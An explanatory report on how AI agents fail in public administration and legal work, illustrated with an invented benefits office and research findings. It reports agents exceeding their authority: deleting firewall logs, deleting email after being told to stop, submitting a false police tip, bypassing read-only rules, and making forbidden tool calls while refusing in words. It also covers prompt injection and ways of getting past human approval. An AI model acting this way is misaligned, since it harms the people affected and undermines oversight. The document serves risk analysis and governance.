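# How AI agents fail in government and legal work: misread instructions, skipped procedure, data breaches and unauthorised actions

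## What an AI agent is, and four ways it can fail in official work

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. A single-turn chatbot uses such a model to answer one question in writing, and it changes nothing outside the conversation. An agent built on the same model can search a register, update a case file, send a letter or make a payment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes generative AI, which describes what someone should do, from agentic AI, which can try to do it.

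Public bodies, courts and law firms have begun to use agents. These agents can misread instructions, depart from procedures required by law, disclose protected data, or take unauthorised actions.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The Government of Canada gives the example of the request "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week". The software around the model passes it this request, along with standing instructions about the agent's role and a description of each available tool. The model produces a plan to look up the calendars, find a free hour, create the event and notify the user. It then produces a tool call, which is a short structured request to another program (here the calendar) that names an operation and its inputs. The calendar program executes the request and returns a result, such as a list of free hours. The software adds that result to the text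 the model works from, and the model produces the next call. The loop runs until the model writes a closing message instead of a call or reaches a limit the designers set on time, cost or steps.

The model only produces text. Tools carry out what it writes, so what an agent can do depends on its tools and their settings. The results from those tools are added to the same text as the instructions. When an agent reads an incoming email or a scanned exhibit, the contents appear alongside the manager's instructions, and the model may treat them as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

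Published descriptions of an agent's parts agree closely. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Memory is information the agent stores and can retrieve later, sometimes across sessions and users. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds planning and the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other. It also adds two protective parts, logging and controls such as access limits and human approvals.

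Permissions determine what each tool can reach. An agent may have permission only to read a database or also to write to it, and it may work in an isolated test environment or send data to outside services. A newer type, the computer-use agent, operates a screen, mouse and keyboard. IMDA points out that such an agent can take any action a person could take with a computer and browser, which makes it much harder to list in advance everything it can do.

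Not every run begins with a person typing a request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents that start when a preset condition occurs and that create further agents for parts of a task. It also warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because both the model's output and the material it reads vary. An agent that passes one test may therefore act differently later.

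### Degrees of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they do before a person checks their work. The Government of Canada illustrates this with four ways of arranging the same meeting.

| Level | What the software does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests available times | Choosing a time and sending the invitations |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation | Approving the draft |
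| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting from a one-line instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user | Giving the instruction and reading the notification |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes in availability, proposes or carries out a new time within set limits, and passes on exceptions | Setting the limits and dealing with the exceptions |

The important change comes at level 3, the first level at which a result can take effect before a person sees it. This matters little for a meeting, which anyone can move, but a letter telling a claimant that her benefit has ended is harder to take back.

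IMDA also distinguishes autonomy from what it calls action-space, the range of things an agent can do with its tools. An agent that can freely search and read any file but change none has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can modify files, but only with human approval at each step, has less autonomy and a larger action-space. In the framework's risk assessment, autonomy and the complexity of the task mainly affect how likely an error is, while the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions affect how bad it will be. An office that considers only autonomy will therefore overlook how serious an error could be.

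### Official work, permission and authority

An official has less freedom to accept an agent's mistakes than someone who uses one to book a restaurant. Her powers come from legislation, and she can delegate them only as far as the law allows. Legislation often also sets a statutory procedure for making a decision, which can include notice to the person affected, a hearing, a time limit and written reasons. Government files hold medical reports, tax records and details of family circumstances that people had to hand over, and a law firm's files hold what clients told their lawyers in confidence. Someone also has to answer for the result. The Government of Canada holds a designated human owner accountable even when the agent acts on its own within approved permissions.

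These conditions make it necessary to distinguish permission from authority. Permission is what the computer system technically lets an agent do, while authority is what the law, the institution or the person in charge has allowed it to do, which may be less.

In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to its file system so that it can install security patches on company devices. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply the patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider has no authority to order the deletion, but the agent's permissions cover it, and any access check in the system tests only those permissions.

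The opposite mismatch, authority without permission, does less damage. The tool refuses, the task stops, and somebody notices.

Published terms do not always reflect this distinction. IMDA's framework gives "authority" as another name for action-space, which depends on the tools an agent may use and the permissions on them. A few pages later, it describes unauthorised actions as those outside an agent's "permitted scope or authority", such as acting without human approval required by an instruction, a company policy or a standard operating procedure. Official work needs the second meaning, because the first counts anything the tools allow as authorised, even when a required approval is missing.

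### Four categories and one benefits office

An invented example shows how the four failures differ. A benefits office has several hundred overdue periodic reviews. Regulations require the office to write to each claimant, allow fourteen days for a reply and give written reasons for any change. Only a designated officer may suspend or reduce a payment. The office's agent can read claimants' files, change the status of a case and send letters and emails. It can also alter payments, because nobody restricted its account at installation. On Monday the manager types "clear the overdue reviews by Friday". She means that the agent should send the missing notices and pass every file whose reply period has already expired to an officer.

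The agent can *misread an instruction* and pursue a goal other than the one intended. In this example, it could take "clear" to mean "empty the overdue list" and mark every review as complete without examining any of them.

*Off-procedure action.* The agent pursues the right goal but skips, reorders or replaces a required step. For example, it could send the missing notices on Monday and present those cases as ready for decision on Friday, ten days before the claimants' deadline to reply.

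A *data breach* occurs when, without a lawful basis, someone gains access to protected information or the agent discloses, loses or alters it. For example, while trying to get a missing pay record, the agent could email a claimant's medical report to her former employer.

In an *unauthorised operation*, the agent acts outside its authority, even if its permissions allow the act. For example, it could suspend payments to claimants who have not answered. The payment system accepts the command, but the power to suspend payments belongs to the designated officer.

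Real cases seldom fit only one category. The main category depends on the first point, counting forward from the instruction, at which the agent's actions departed from what the person in charge intended, what the rules prescribed, or what anyone had authorised. Later departures count as further failures within the same incident. For example, the agent that empties the overdue list also skips the notices, and it may have no authority to complete a review at all. The case is still mainly a misread instruction, because the agent's plan was wrong before it took any of those steps, and a lock on the notice step would not have corrected its goal.

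Some cases are harder to classify. If the manager had wanted the agent to ignore the fourteen days, the agent would have understood her correctly. The case would then be an off-procedure action, and the fault would have begun with her. Acting without an approval is an unauthorised operation if the officer's decision is the source of the power to act, as with a suspended payment. It is an off-procedure action if the agent already had that power and a rule only required a second person to check the file first. A data breach is usually outside the agent's authority too, but it is labelled a data breach because that category is narrower. Prompt injection is a cause and has no category of its own. The planted text replaces the manager's instruction without the agent having misunderstood her, so the label depends on the first harmful act that the text causes.

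Telling these failures apart requires a record of what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations may not always have one, because when several agents share a task such as approving payments, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can hide which component caused an error. An office could then know that payments had stopped but not whether the agent had misunderstood the manager or exceeded its authority.

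### One incident, several categories

The Government of Canada describes a failure pattern in a service agent that drafts replies and routes cases. Its designers meant it only to draft, but during a surge in volume it starts causing tickets to close after it drafts replies. This happens because certain reply and routing actions in the ticketing system mark a ticket as resolved unless someone has explicitly prevented it. Some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

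The agent first departed from its design when it went beyond drafting and closed cases, so this is an unauthorised operation even though its permissions allowed the closures. If the department's rules also require a full answer before anyone closes a case, the closures are off-procedure actions too. It is doubtful that the agent misread anything, because the closures appear from the account to be a side effect of the ticketing software. Only a log showing that the agent had planned to reduce the number of open tickets would support a misreading. The visible result is a poor guide to the category, since the benefits-office agent that misunderstands "clear" also leaves a pile of closed cases.

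Other combinations of failures can cause financial harm as well as a data breach. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on access decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, which results in unauthorised access to data and financial manipulation. A privacy team might record only the breach, and a finance team might record only the manipulation.

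### How published risk lists divide the field

Several bodies have published lists of what can go wrong with agents. Most group failures by where in the system they arise or who causes them. The four categories used here group failures by what the agent's act departed from, such as an instruction or a required procedure. They therefore match the published categories only partly, and some overlap more than others.

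The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They cover unauthorised operations most fully, including excessive access rights, stolen identities and outdated access decisions. Data breaches appear in several groups, mostly as the outcome of an attack. The agencies discuss misread instructions briefly under behaviour, where they call misinterpreting human intent a common risk and trace it to ambiguous or poorly defined tasks. They also describe an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts, which meets the goal as worded but defeats its purpose.

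Microsoft's security testers study agent failures from an attacker's point of view. The company's first list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), drew on tests of its own agents, review by teams across the company, and interviews with outside practitioners. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make more serious. The June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, adds seven categories after a year of further tests. Nearly all of them involve an adversary, with examples including poisoned plug-ins, hidden text on a screen, and one agent claiming false permissions to another. In "goal hijacking", for instance, an agent pursues the wrong goal because an attacker put it there, not because a manager worded an instruction loosely. The finding closest to skipped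 procedure is that testers got around human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, partly by wearing reviewers down with requests and partly by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to need review.

IMDA's five types of risk come closest to the four categories. They are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Unauthorised actions and data breaches match directly. IMDA lists misreading as a cause in the planning stage and calls it "semantic misalignment", meaning an incorrect interpretation of what the user intended. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's launch announcement from January 2026, gives unauthorised and erroneous actions as its examples of the new risks.

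In GovTech's framework, Khoo and colleagues link each risk to an agent's components, design or capabilities, and then ask whether it arises from the agent's own failure, outside manipulation or a broken tool. Their draft register includes vague instructions, plans that miss the user's requirements, sensitive data leaking from one user's session into another's, and roles with too many permissions. It also lists official communication as a separate capability, which includes making statements to regulators and courts without human oversight. *Baseline Risks*, a shorter companion list from GovTech Singapore, explains misread instructions more exactly than the others do. It says that an agent with vague instructions may fill in the missing constraints itself and therefore take incorrect steps.

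The table gives the nearest match in each list.

| List | Misread instruction | Off-procedure action | Data breach | Unauthorised operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Short passage under behaviour | No risk group or heading of its own | Across several groups | Fullest coverage |
| Microsoft | Goal hijacking by an attacker | Bypass of human approval | Theft of data as the result of an attack | False claims of permission between agents |
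| IMDA | Cause of error in planning | Example within unauthorised actions | Separate type | Separate type |
| Khoo and colleagues | Vague instructions; plans that miss requirements | Transactions outside approval limits | Leaks through memory and screen access | Excess permissions; privilege escalation |
| GovTech Singapore | Two entries on poor instructions | No entry | Sensitive data kept in memory | Misconfigured or overly broad roles |

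Of the four failures, skipping a required procedure gets the least coverage. The five-nation guidance does not separately address an agent that reaches the right result but skips a step the law requires, and none of the 21 entries in the shorter GovTech list covers one. IMDA comes closest by mentioning standard operating procedures, but an organisation writes its own and can change or waive them, whereas a benefits office cannot waive the fourteen days the law requires.

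The omission is defensible because these documents serve banks and software firms as well as ministries, and no general list can cover what each statute requires before a decision. How authors choose their entries may also contribute. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support, and a failure to give notice is more likely to be reported in an appeal tribunal than in either.

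The Government of Canada, writing only for its own departments, goes further than the general lists. It warns that agents may fail to comply with the law in grants, procurement and decisions about rights or services. It tells departments to map the process in detail and ask their lawyers and programme experts what restrictions apply. Each office still has to write its own list of required steps. Without that list, an office could address every entry in the table above and still have an agent that puts claimants' cases before an officer ten days too early.

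## Why acting in many steps carries different risks from answering once

The benefits office in the earlier example receives a letter from a claimant saying she began a part-time job on 4/7/2026, meaning 4 July. The language model reads the date in the American order, as 7 April.

If the office uses a single-turn chatbot, an officer pastes in the letter, asks when the job began and gets the answer "7 April". The register has not changed yet, and she may notice that the claimant's payslips only start in July. She may also miss the error, but the wrong date enters the register only if she types it in herself.

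An agent with write access to the register enters 7 April, which triggers an automatic letter telling the claimant that she worked for almost three months without declaring it. A later step calculates an overpayment from the same date. The next periodic review relies on the register, where 7 April looks like any other verified fact, and nobody checks the date against the original letter.

The model made the same mistake both times. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a chat can cause harm only through the user, while an agent can cause it directly.

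### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it completes n steps without an error is then p to the power n. If p is 0.99, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is about 0.61, so roughly four runs in ten contain at least one error. For 99% of 50-step runs to contain no errors, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

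This arithmetic can overstate the risk of failure. An agent that has entered 7 April may later fetch a payroll record, see that the job began in July and correct the entry, but the formula still counts the run as a failure. Errors also tend to share a cause. An agent that reads one date in the American order will probably read others the same way, so its errors are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts.

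It can also understate the risk, especially when one agent checks another's work. If one agent misreads 1% of dates and a second agent independently misses 1% of those errors, only one date in 10,000 ends up wrong. If both agents use the same model and read dates the same way, the figure is closer to one in 100. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse". They also warn that agents working together may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

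Agents repair some errors, but they also ignore a good deal of evidence that something is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks. In the main group of runs, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and surfaced much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, the agents had this evidence but either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet checked its annotations against human readers. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

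An agent's errors can carry forward through the document it edits as well as through its own text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit work documents and then reverse each edit. Perfect work would restore the original. Every edit ran in a fresh session, so damage could carry over only through the file, as the wrong date does through the register. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the original after two edits and 71.5 after twenty. The losses slowed but did not stop. If each pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first, the final score would have been about 56. Short trials were also a poor guide to long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

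### Average success, repeated success and caseloads

A supplier usually reports average success, the share of all attempts that came out right. An office also needs to know whether the agent will handle the same kind of case correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. If testers run a task n times and c attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is

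pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. A related measure, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can generate ten versions and keep the one that works, but an office cannot send a claimant ten letters and keep the best.

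*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten. Its average success rate is 80%, but its estimated pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all of eight trials, is 1/45, or 2.2%. That estimate is very noisy because it rests on ten trials of one task. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every attempt would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. The formula is accurate on average, but testers need many tasks or many more than eight trials to get a reliable estimate.

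Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks twenty times each, including booking changes, insurance claims and requests for staff access. Automated checks compared the final records with what each task required. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks correctly on all twenty attempts. If every attempt at every task had carried the same independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks all twenty times, so its failures were clustered in particular tasks. It succeeded about 36% of the time on the tasks it failed at least once. Kimi-K3 was nine percentage points behind on average success but thirty points behind on the share of tasks completed correctly all twenty times.

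Even a low error rate affects many people in a large caseload. An agent that makes an error in 0.5% of files gets 100 people's cases wrong across 20,000 files. Fifty officers with the same error rate, handling 400 files each, would also make about 100 errors, but their errors would probably differ from one another, and colleagues would have months to notice them. The agent's errors may all affect the same group, such as everyone who writes the day before the month.

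### Speed, and effects nobody can undo

Checking those 20,000 files at five minutes each would take one officer about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year. If the agent finishes over a weekend, the office has to hold back the results, check a sample, or let the actions take effect before anyone has checked them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville note that people who delegate work may lack the time or expertise to review it.

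A late check helps less when the action is hard to reverse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can stop a harmful sentence but cannot recall an email or payment that an agent has already sent. In the benefits example, an officer can restore the old register entry in a minute if the system kept it. The officer can also send a second letter to correct the first, but the claimant may already have borrowed money to repay a debt she never owed.

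Restarting an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. Ordinary payment software can attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system detects and ignores repeats. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent writes its request afresh after a restart, so the new request may not match the old key and the agent may pay twice.

They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner" instead of finding him in the directory, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have ended the wait but left the account under the wrong name.

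### What the agent reads and what its account can do

An officer using a chatbot chooses what to paste into it, whereas an agent fetches files, emails and web pages for itself, including some that neither the officer nor her manager has seen. Some of that text may be written to manipulate the agent, which is known as prompt injection, but ordinary text can cause errors too. In the document-editing experiment, Laban and colleagues found that the models did more damage to a file when they were also given related but irrelevant files.

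The agent also holds credentials. A chatbot may suggest looking up a former partner's address, but someone with access has to do it, and the system can record that person's name. An agent can run the same search itself because its account already has permission. A model that declines to explain the search might still run it, so several research groups have compared what models refuse in conversation with what they do when they have tools.

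### Tracing the cause afterwards

A chatbot's mistake appears in a single answer, next to the question that prompted it. If an agent enters a wrong date in a register, the error may first show up several steps later, in an overpayment calculation. An investigator who starts with the calculation could easily blame it instead of the date.

Careful readers disagree about where a failure began. Wang and colleagues could compare their findings for 88 of the failed runs with those of people who had marked the decisive mistake. In 37 of these runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than those people did, often in a plan or list of facts that already contained the wrong assumption.

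Sometimes no agent produced the final answer. A text search of 58 runs found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer anyway. The existing labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, usually the one that browsed the web. An office that relied on such labels would retrain or replace the wrong component.

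### The same models in chat and as agents

Khoo and colleagues cite three 2025 studies that found agents more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they are built on. Tests on newer models still find this gap, though its size varies widely.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in regulated fields such as finance, employment and law. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in words while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. The tests counted attempted calls, some of which a well-configured system might have blocked.

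*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller or older open models on matched requests, first in plain chat and then with tools. The last column of the table covers only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, share that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
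| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The presence of tools may not account for the whole gap, since only the prompts in the versions with tools named the tools to use.

Giving a model tools appears to reduce its refusals more than calling it an agent does. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), two small open models refused harmful requests less often when they had tools available, and less often still when the task was to act with them. Framing the requests as agent work did not reduce refusals.

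The software around a model also affects the risk. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside five scientific agent systems. When harmful requests were made directly, some systems increased compliance, while one, STELLA, left it level or slightly lower for all four models. The gaps were larger under an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 2% of requests when the model was alone and on 38–60% inside an agent system. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to 8–30%.

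These experiments show that an office cannot judge an agent by testing its model in a chat window. However, they all used requests for harmful acts, so they don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes when an honest manager asks it to clear overdue reviews.

The document-editing experiment offers a more direct comparison for ordinary work. Four models did worse when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code than when they wrote out the edited document themselves. They lost another six points on average, though GPT 5.4 lost only about three. The researchers used a basic agent system and say a more sophisticated one might do better.

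### One turn or many

In both a multi-turn conversation and an agent's run, the model's early guesses stay in the text it continues from. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 models did the same tasks when they received the full instruction at once and when a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instruction came in pieces. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording explained little of the loss.

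The models mainly became less consistent. Their best attempts became 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to fill in missing details themselves, give a complete answer too early and keep building on it even after the user had supplied the correct information. Repeating everything the user had said at each turn recovered only 15–20% of the loss in the two models tested this way.

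Newer models have the same problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 with users who added to or changed their requests along the way. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than with a single complete request. On a programming test, several agents, including GPT 5.1, used all 100 of their allowed tool calls.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such losses to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. It reports that a method aimed at that gap substantially reduces the loss. The same gap exists when an agent runs for fifty steps after one vague instruction, but the user has fewer chances to close it.

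### Harm from chatbots, and where agents do better

Having a person review an answer before acting on it helps only if that person can judge the answer. An officer with 80 letters to process may copy the date "7 April" without checking it, and lawyers have filed citations that a chatbot invented. Members of the public may have nothing to check an answer against. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on the next. A patient who acts on a wrong follow-up answer can be harmed even though the chatbot changed nothing outside the conversation.

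More steps do not always make an agent less safe. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents handled harmful requests more safely after completing a few ordinary tasks than at the very start. The improvement came mainly from having the requests for those tasks in the agent's history.

Agents can also look things up. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models answered questions better when they could search documents than when they relied on memory, although their answers still got worse when the question arrived in pieces. A chatbot with only the claimant's letter must guess whether 4/7 means 7 April or 4 July, while an agent can check the payroll record, provided it does so before writing to the register.

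## How agents misread instructions

When a benefits office manager tells an agent to "clear the overdue reviews by Friday", she leaves out most of what she knows about the job. An experienced colleague would fill the gaps from memory, but an agent fills them from its standing instructions, the files it can read and its model's predictions of what is likely to come next.

### Six routes to the wrong goal

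Some words have two ordinary meanings, such as "clear", which can mean finish the work or just empty the list. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from missing information that the task requires. It also found that vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than an obvious gap. Agents given a phrase such as "the file" often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail altogether may help them notice that something is missing.

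People also leave out limits that seem too obvious to state. The manager may want the agent to leave files under appeal alone, because a tribunal is already dealing with them, but not think to say so. Something similar happened when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent practice tasks on random web pages and carry them out. According to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up sighting of a suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives.

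When a fact is missing, an agent may fill in a likely one. *Rizika a mitigace AI agentů* ("Risks and mitigation of AI agents"), a training sheet from the Czech Digital and Information Agency (DIA), describes an agent that replaces a missing hearing date or file number with what usually appears there. If most hearings take place on Tuesdays at ten, the agent will probably write Tuesday at ten, and the invented date will look exactly like a real one. The agency recommends a standing instruction for the agent to write "not found in the source" and suggest how to obtain the detail. It gives no figures on how well this works, but a clerk can at least see that the detail is missing. Guessing can also change the goal. If a manager writes "send the file to her lawyer" and the file names two lawyers, the agent may pick the one who appears more often.

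An agent can also follow the words of a request but defeat its purpose. If the manager asks for "no overdue reviews on Friday", the agent could move every due date to next month. This differs from misreading an ambiguous term, because nobody in the office would think she could have meant that. Similarly, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice about the police tip says the model treated anything not on a list of forbidden acts as acceptable.

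Two instructions can also conflict. The benefits office's standing instructions give claimants fourteen days to reply, but on Monday the manager asks for everything by Friday. Unless the agent knows which instruction takes priority, it has to ask or guess. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested a similar conflict with programming agents. A simulated user requested a feature that required changing a particular file, while the project's rules prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection in 100 sessions each. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 13. In one of these sessions, Kimi K3 called the rule a "hard constraint" in its written reasoning and concluded that it needed to work around the rule.

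An agent can lose an early instruction during a long task. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software may shorten or drop older material as a run grows. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait apparently disappeared when the software condensed the mail. The agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because her question had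 just put the rule back into the text the model was working from.

Similarly, an AI agent in the benefits office that is told to pass every suspension to an officer could do so for the first fifty files but have lost the instruction by the three-hundredth.

### What "clear the overdue reviews" could mean

Suppose 400 reviews are overdue. The office never sent a notice in 240 of them, and in the other 160 the claimant's fourteen days have run out. The manager's instruction has at least four readings.

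| Reading | What the agent would do | What it can find out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the list | Mark all 400 reviews complete | The register may define "complete" as decided by an officer |
| Finish every review | Prepare all 400 for a decision by Friday | 240 claimants would not get their fourteen days |
| Move each file to its next step | Send 240 notices and pass 160 files to an officer | Fits both the rules and the deadline |
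| Deal only with files that are ready | Pass 160 files to an officer and leave the rest | Fits the rules, but 240 reviews make no progress |

The agent can rule out the first two readings without asking anyone, by looking up the regulations, the register's definition of "complete" and the date of each notice. The choice between the other two depends on whether the manager wants the letters to go out at once or to be held until she has enough staff to handle the replies. If no file records her preference, the agent has to ask her.

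The agent should ask about the instruction after reading the files and before sending the first letter. If it asked what "clear" means at the start, the person who gave the instruction would have to explain things the files already show. It would be better to tell her that it plans to send 240 notices, pass 160 files to the designated officer and leave appeals alone, and ask her to confirm the plan.

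Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much less a clarification helps the later it arrives. They gave agents incomplete tasks, prevented them from asking questions, and supplied the missing information at different points during the task. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal completed 40% of tasks at least once in three attempts. Learning it after 10% of the expected actions raised this to 78%, close to the 80% achieved with complete instructions. Success fell to 50% when the information came after 30% of the actions, and after 70% it no longer helped.

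Information about which data source to use lost its value more slowly and still helped slightly at the halfway point. These percentages are rough because some groups in this part of the study were very small. In the paper's programming results, agents that learned a missing constraint after 90% of the actions succeeded on 68% of tasks, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none.

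An office should ask even earlier than the experiment suggests, because an agent that is 10 percent of the way through 240 letters has already sent 24 of them.

### When a question is worth the interruption

*Value of Information* (2026) has the agent decide whether to ask a question or act. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better it expects the result to be with an answer than if it acted now, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

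In the simplest case, the agent has one likely reading, which is wrong with probability p. Acting on a wrong reading costs L, and interrupting the manager costs c. If her answer would settle the matter, acting without it has an expected cost of p × L, so the agent should ask when

p × L > c

If her answer would resolve the error only some of the time, the left side shrinks in proportion. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar idea, expected regret, to explain when people ask questions. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

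Suppose an interruption takes ten minutes of the manager's time, including the time to get back to her own work. The agent could add an internal label to 240 files, and a colleague could remove all the labels in half an hour. It could also send 240 letters, but each wrong letter would take half an hour of calls and corrections.

| | Internal label (reversible) | Letters (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
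| Cost of a wrong reading | 30 minutes | 7,200 minutes, or 120 hours |
| Expected cost if p is 10% | 3 minutes | 720 minutes, or 12 hours |
| Cost of asking | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Asking is worthwhile if p exceeds | 33% | 0.14% |

The agent should add the label without asking, but ask before sending the letters. The calculation for the letters counts only staff time, not the harm to claimants, so the case for asking is stronger than it appears in the table. The label counts as reversible only if it does not trigger anything else, such as an automatic letter.

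The rule depends on the agent's estimate of p. If the true probability of a misreading is 10% but the agent puts it at 0.1%, it will calculate an expected cost of 7.2 minutes and send the letters without asking. Agents make this kind of mistake. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes three recurring patterns of failure. In one of them, the agent is overconfident in a wrong belief and shows no sign of noticing a gap in its information.

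Agents also respond weakly to how much harm a mistake could do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents the same operations in a contained setting and in a shared or production setting, where errors affect other people and nobody can undo them. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs in the contained setting and 64.0% in the other. An office therefore has good reason to decide for itself which actions an agent must ask about first, because it usually knows which ones are irreversible.

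### Tests with incomplete instructions

To measure how much incomplete instructions reduce agents' performance, Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks that agents could already do. They created 285 incomplete versions, with gaps in the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. For example, "list top customers" does not say whether to rank customers by revenue or by number of orders. A second language model simulated the user and answered questions about the missing details.

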